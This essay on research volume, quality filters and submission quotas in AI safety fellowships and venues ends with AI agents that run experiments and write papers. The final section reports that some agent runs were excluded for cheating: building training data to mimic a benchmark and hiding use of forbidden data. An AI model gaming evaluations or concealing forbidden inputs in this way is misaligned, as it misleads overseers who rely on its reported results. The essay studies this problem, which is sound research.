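Correction should make extreme harm from papers rarer than extreme benefit. Researchers are more likely to test a widely used result, and it should lose users if they refute it, while a sound result can stay in use for decades. The psychology evidence suggests that correction can be slow. It may be faster in AI safety when the models and code are public, because another team can repeat an experiment in days. It will be slower when only one company has access to the model.

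The largest possible harm from a weak paper is that a faulty test persuades a developer that a dangerous system is safe. The damage could far exceed everything the field spends on papers. A developer would normally rely on several tests, which lowers the chance that one error is decisive, unless the tests share the same flaw. As discussed earlier, the total risk of catastrophe limits how much good a paper can do. Harm is also limited, since a paper can't raise that risk above 100%, but this limit is too high to be very reassuring.

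### Ignored papers and believed papers

A weak paper that is ignored wastes its budget and some attention, and this waste is fairly predictable and grows with the number of papers. If people believe the paper, the harm depends on how many of them rely on it, what they use it for and how long the error lasts. Averaging the two kinds of paper makes most weak papers look more harmful than they are and the few influential ones look less harmful than they are.

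A wrong result matters much less if nobody relies on it, and most papers are closer to being ignored than to being widely used. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, and only 1.3% receive more than 50. The paper models a system in which researchers mainly replicate findings that have attracted interest, roughly the most cited tenth. If citations follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 1.2, those papers receive about 47% of all citations, so checking a tenth of the literature would cover nearly half of its use.

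Citation counts don't distinguish valuable papers from wrong ones that researchers believed, so a program that reports only its most cited papers may be counting some of its most harmful papers as successes.

Serious errors can also be so rare that most programs never produce one. Suppose one paper in five is wrong, one in a hundred becomes the basis for work by 20 teams, and wrong papers are as likely to be built on as correct ones. Then one paper in 500 is both wrong and widely used. Each such paper costs $800,000, or $1,600 when spread over all 500 papers, which is close to the attention cost of an unread paper. Yet a program that produces 100 papers has only an 18% chance of producing even one such error, so anyone judging by its record alone will usually conclude that weak papers only waste time.

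## Can programs keep the volume and reduce its costs?

A program can run a hundred projects but publish fewer papers, stop funding some projects early, and check results before others rely on them. Journals and conferences can also limit what they accept. These measures save readers' time or catch errors, but any of them could remove the rare project that was supposed to justify the rest.

### Publishing only some of the results

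Suppose 100 finished papers include one hit worth $1 million, and the rest are worth nothing to readers. By the earlier estimates, each paper costs other people about $1,550 to $2,750 in attention, plus an average of $1,600 through errors that later teams build on. If the program ranks the papers by a score that correlates at 0.3 with the log of their value, dropping the lowest ten saves $31,500 to $43,500. The chance of dropping the hit is 1% to 2%, an expected loss of $10,000 to $20,000. Dropping the lowest fifty saves $157,500 to $217,500, but the chance of losing the hit rises to about 20%, an expected loss of $200,000. In this example, dropping ten papers is worthwhile, but dropping fifty gains little or nothing.

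A threshold should work better if it tests whether a paper is sound rather than whether it will be important. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an online journal, already uses such a threshold. According to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors should accept a paper if good evidence supports its claims and at least some readers would want to know the findings, even if its significance is modest. A fellowship could ask somebody outside the team to rerun the main experiment and compare the method with a simple baseline. These checks would seldom block a hit, because a result that fails them probably wasn't one. An important idea with rough evidence might fail, though, so fellows should be free to post it as an untested proposal.

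### Short notes on failures

If a program publishes less, other teams may repeat failures they never heard about. A short note describing a failure can prevent this and takes much less work than a paper. At the $69.25 an hour used earlier for reviewers, a note that takes eight hours to write costs about $550. It pays for itself if it has at least a 1.4% chance of stopping another team from spending $40,000 on the same failed approach.

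*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system that programs could copy, although its researchers were AI agents. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a "mini-paper" on the motivation, earlier work, method and data. The system froze this text before the result came in, so the agent couldn't change its reasons to fit the outcome. The result and code then went onto a shared forum, where other agents could build on them. A fellow could write a page like this in the second week and add a paragraph at the end about what happened.

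A careless note can also cause later fellows to miss a hit. If it reports only that an idea didn't work, they may avoid a good idea that the first team tested badly. The note should therefore give the size of the experiment and the smallest effect it could have detected.

### Funding in stages

Staged funding saves money by stopping weak projects early, and it saves readers' attention because those projects never become papers. Suppose a full project costs $40,000, including $10,000 for the first few weeks. With $4 million, a program can finish 100 projects, or it can start 200 and extend the most promising third. Assume that value is log-normal with σ = 1.2 and that abandoned projects are worth nothing. If early results have a correlation of 0.5 with the log of final value, the staged program is worth as much as 113 average projects. If the correlation is 0.3, it is worth only 94. The two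 programs are worth the same at a correlation of about 0.36.

Staging looks better to a funder who cares mainly about hits. With a correlation of 0.5, the program abandons about 15% of the projects that would have reached the top 1%, but it starts twice as many projects, so it finishes 1.7 times as many top-1% projects. Even with a correlation of 0.3, it finishes 1.3 times as many. These figures assume that the extra 100 projects are as good as the others and that there are enough mentors for all 200.

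This works only if programs are selective about which fellows they extend, but MATS grants most extension requests. A stricter program would put more pressure on fellows to show results quickly, and could lose high-impact work that starts slowly.

### Approval by a mentor

A program could require a mentor to approve each paper and state what they checked. This would catch the most errors if the mentor looked at the code and raw results, but that takes hours that mentors may not have. A mentor who co-authors the paper benefits from its publication and may approve it too easily. Mentors may also block a high-impact paper because they dislike its unusual idea, so fellows need some way to publish without approval.

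The nearest equivalent at a conference is ICLR's new rule for 2027, which lets each author submit at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of submissions in 2026 were papers of this kind. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

With 19,525 submissions and an overall acceptance rate of 27%, that works out to roughly 450 accepted papers. A complete ban would have excluded all of them, and ICLR says many were excellent. The one-paper limit is much milder because it affects only people with several such papers, who accounted for about 40% of the group. It still gives newcomers a reason to list a qualified reviewer who did none of the work as a co-author. ICLR says it is watching for this practice, known as gift authorship.

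### Lower tiers and public rejections

Some venues accept more papers without asking everyone to pay attention to all of them. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that the 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters. The chairs accepted more papers as virtual posters if they met the workshop's standard. This saves time for attendees but not for reviewers, who have to judge the papers first. Some hits will probably end up as virtual posters, given how rarely the two NeurIPS committees agreed on the best papers. But those papers are still public, so readers can find them later.

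Rejecting papers with fabricated references before review also saves reviewers' time. An invented reference is easy to confirm, and it shows that the authors didn't check their text. The workshop's chairs looked at every paper their software flagged, so they were unlikely to reject a careful paper by mistake. A sloppy paper can still contain an important result, but its authors can correct the references and submit it elsewhere. The check will probably catch fewer papers over time, because authors can use similar software to remove invented references without improving the research.

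Arditi and colleagues also suggest publishing every submission, including rejected ones, under its authors' names after review, to give authors more reason to stand behind what they submit. ICLR already does this. TMLR keeps rejected papers public but lets authors stay anonymous, and those who reveal their names can't submit a revised version there.

The evidence on whether this deters weak papers is mixed. When the workshop's chairs asked for permission to reproduce heavily AI-written abstracts, nearly all the authors refused, which suggests they cared about their reputations. But ICLR has published authors' names since it began open reviewing, and its submissions have still grown enormously. Publishing rejected papers helps preserve hits that reviewers missed, but it could discourage a newcomer with a strange idea from submitting.

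### TMLR's annual budget

Quotas limit how much each author can submit, which forces prolific authors to choose their best work. A commenter under the analysis by Arditi and colleagues wrote that single-author papers at TMLR had increased 13-fold in a year, and that the journal's new quotas took this into account. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, derived the formula behind them. A paper with *a* authors costs each of them

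f(a) = 1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

TMLR allows two papers a year for someone who always writes alone and nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors. Everyone starts the year with a budget of 2, and a solo paper uses 1. For nine papers with nine authors to use exactly the whole budget, each must use 2/9, or about 0.22, which requires a *p* of about 0.54.

An author who submits one solo paper therefore has a budget of 1 left. That is enough for four nine-author papers, which use 0.89 in total, but not for a fifth. Rejected papers also count against the budget, even those an editor rejects without review, so authors have a reason to hold back work that isn't ready. TMLR doubles the budget for its reviewers and editors.

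The rule could block a high-impact paper because every author needs enough budget to submit it. A four-author paper uses about 0.37 units of each author's budget, so a mentor with the doubled budget of 4 can submit ten such papers in a year. If the mentor has twelve fellows with one paper each, two of them can't submit to TMLR with the mentor as a co-author, however good their results are. Shah makes the same objection to fixed caps, under which a senior researcher who reaches the limit can block junior colleagues.

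The formula also has a loophole, because Shah shows that authors can gain credit by adding names unless *p* is 1. Suppose the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) of the credit, a model that surveys of researchers support. Two solo papers then earn 2 units of credit, while leading nine papers with nine authors each earns about 3.2. The eight extra authors also have to spend their own budgets, which makes this harder but not impossible.

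ICLR uses a simpler cap of 20 papers per author. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted, so the cap probably excludes few papers worth accepting. Rejecting one person's extra papers also affects their co-authors, so it matters how a venue enforces the cap. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) used 11 years of ICLR data to test a better way of choosing which papers to reject, and reports that it could reduce unnecessary rejections by up to 19%.

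None of these quotas would reduce fellowships' output much, because most fellows write only one paper. The quotas mainly affect people who submit many papers and mentors who put their names on all of their fellows' work.

### Can later filters contain a large inflow?

All of these remedies let many people in at the start and rely on selection later. Ryan Kidd of MATS defends this approach in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a forum post in which he discloses his conflict of interest as the founder of an AI safety organization. He argues that if outreach attracts many weak candidates, funders can set high standards for grants, and selective programs can set high standards for admission. Forums can change their moderation or make weak posts less visible, and funders can slow the field's growth as a last resort. Kidd also doubts that growth must lower average quality, since most smart people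 don't yet work on AI safety. He expects a larger field to have more impact overall even if average quality does fall.

In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a commenter who had long evaluated grants replied that such filters would stop working. People who fail to get in may feel that the field owes them resources and start working against the process that rejected them. They learn to imitate what selectors look for, so applications, recommendations and publications become less informative. In the worst case, organized groups try to weaken the field's judgment to gain entry. The commenter compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades. Another commenter worried about growing too quickly, because newcomers need time to absorb what a field already knows before they teach the next group.

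Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards with every program for four years and had felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though he said he might be naive about this. The acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and measures of technical ability such as mentors' ratings had risen. The critic thought the typical participant had clearly become worse, and that many couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. A fellow who had attended two programs guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the earlier one.

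A falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the question, because it would also fall if many more people learned to write convincing applications. Kidd and the critic also judged different abilities, as Kidd mostly cited technical skill and the critic cared more about understanding the risks. MATS could test both claims by having the same judges grade work from early and recent fellows without knowing which was which.

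If the critic is even partly right, producing more papers could leave readers finding fewer hits. In the earlier model of limited reading, a filter that is right 80% of the time lets readers find 8.7 hits among 1,000 papers. If doubling output lowers the filter's accuracy to 70%, they find only 8.1. Kidd's argument therefore depends on filters staying about as accurate as they are now while the field grows.

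### Publishing outside peer review

Many AI safety researchers skip an existing filter, formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticizes the field for building its own system of funders, training programs and forums, in which researchers often publish without such review. It argues that ideas get too little scrutiny and that research concentrates on a few popular topics. Some researchers in natural language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods.

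The usual objection to peer review is that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers online before they appear at a conference. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers at all.

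Speed is a good reason to post a preprint before review, but not to skip review. Most machine learning researchers already post a preprint and submit the paper for review. The delay also matters less for a fellowship paper that has already taken months. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed three reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual venues. Two had little to do with speed. The researchers said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they didn't know how to write such papers. The third reason, that they were too busy and nobody wanted to, is more closely related to speed.

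The main value of peer review here is that somebody outside a close-knit group looks for errors. It would not reliably identify the highest-impact papers, since reviewers are poor at ranking strong papers. A program could get much of the error-checking benefit by paying an outside researcher to review each paper before it goes online, which might take a week instead of three months.

### When AI agents write the papers

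AI agents can now write code, run experiments and produce a complete paper, so a program could increase its output without adding fellows. This helps only if somebody can check the results, and some kinds of research take much more work to check than others.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

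The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed sensible hypotheses, but discarded them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In one project, the agent tried six ways of detecting a change in a model's input data, abandoned them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. The expert reviewer called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. If other researchers had believed the paper, they might have given up on a promising idea.

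Model use cost about $1,000 to $1,200 per agent. MATS spends $39,000 on one fellow's stipend and computing, which would cover model use for more than 30 such papers, but not the cost of running the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues report that they studied only two papers partly because in-depth grading takes experts days. If an expert needs two days per paper, checking 30 would take twelve working weeks, the length of the fellowship.

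AI reviewers might reduce this burden. They found many of the same problems as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether that reviewer would recognize a good one. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. The human graders also knew that AI had written the papers. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, though newer models may do better. For open-ended questions, this evidence suggests that agents would currently add many papers but few high-impact ones.

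Agents do much better when a computer can measure success. Chen, an Anthropic fellow, and colleagues asked agents to reduce ten known problems in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on several benchmarks. The top method for each problem also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

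The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed something. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. But the attempts were cheap. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher received for eight hours.

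This supports making many attempts, but not writing many papers. Readers need to hear about only a few of the 150 methods tested for a problem, and the rest can stay in a searchable archive. As in the Bing experiments, this depends on a quick measure of success, and the measure has to be hard to cheat. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the agents' runs for cheating, such as building training data to imitate the benchmark or hiding the use of forbidden data. Even a few such runs could fill the top of the ranking, like the rare but extreme reviewing errors discussed earlier.

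Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the most promising ones. Fellows in programs that follow this advice would spend more time designing tests and checking results, and less time writing up additional methods.
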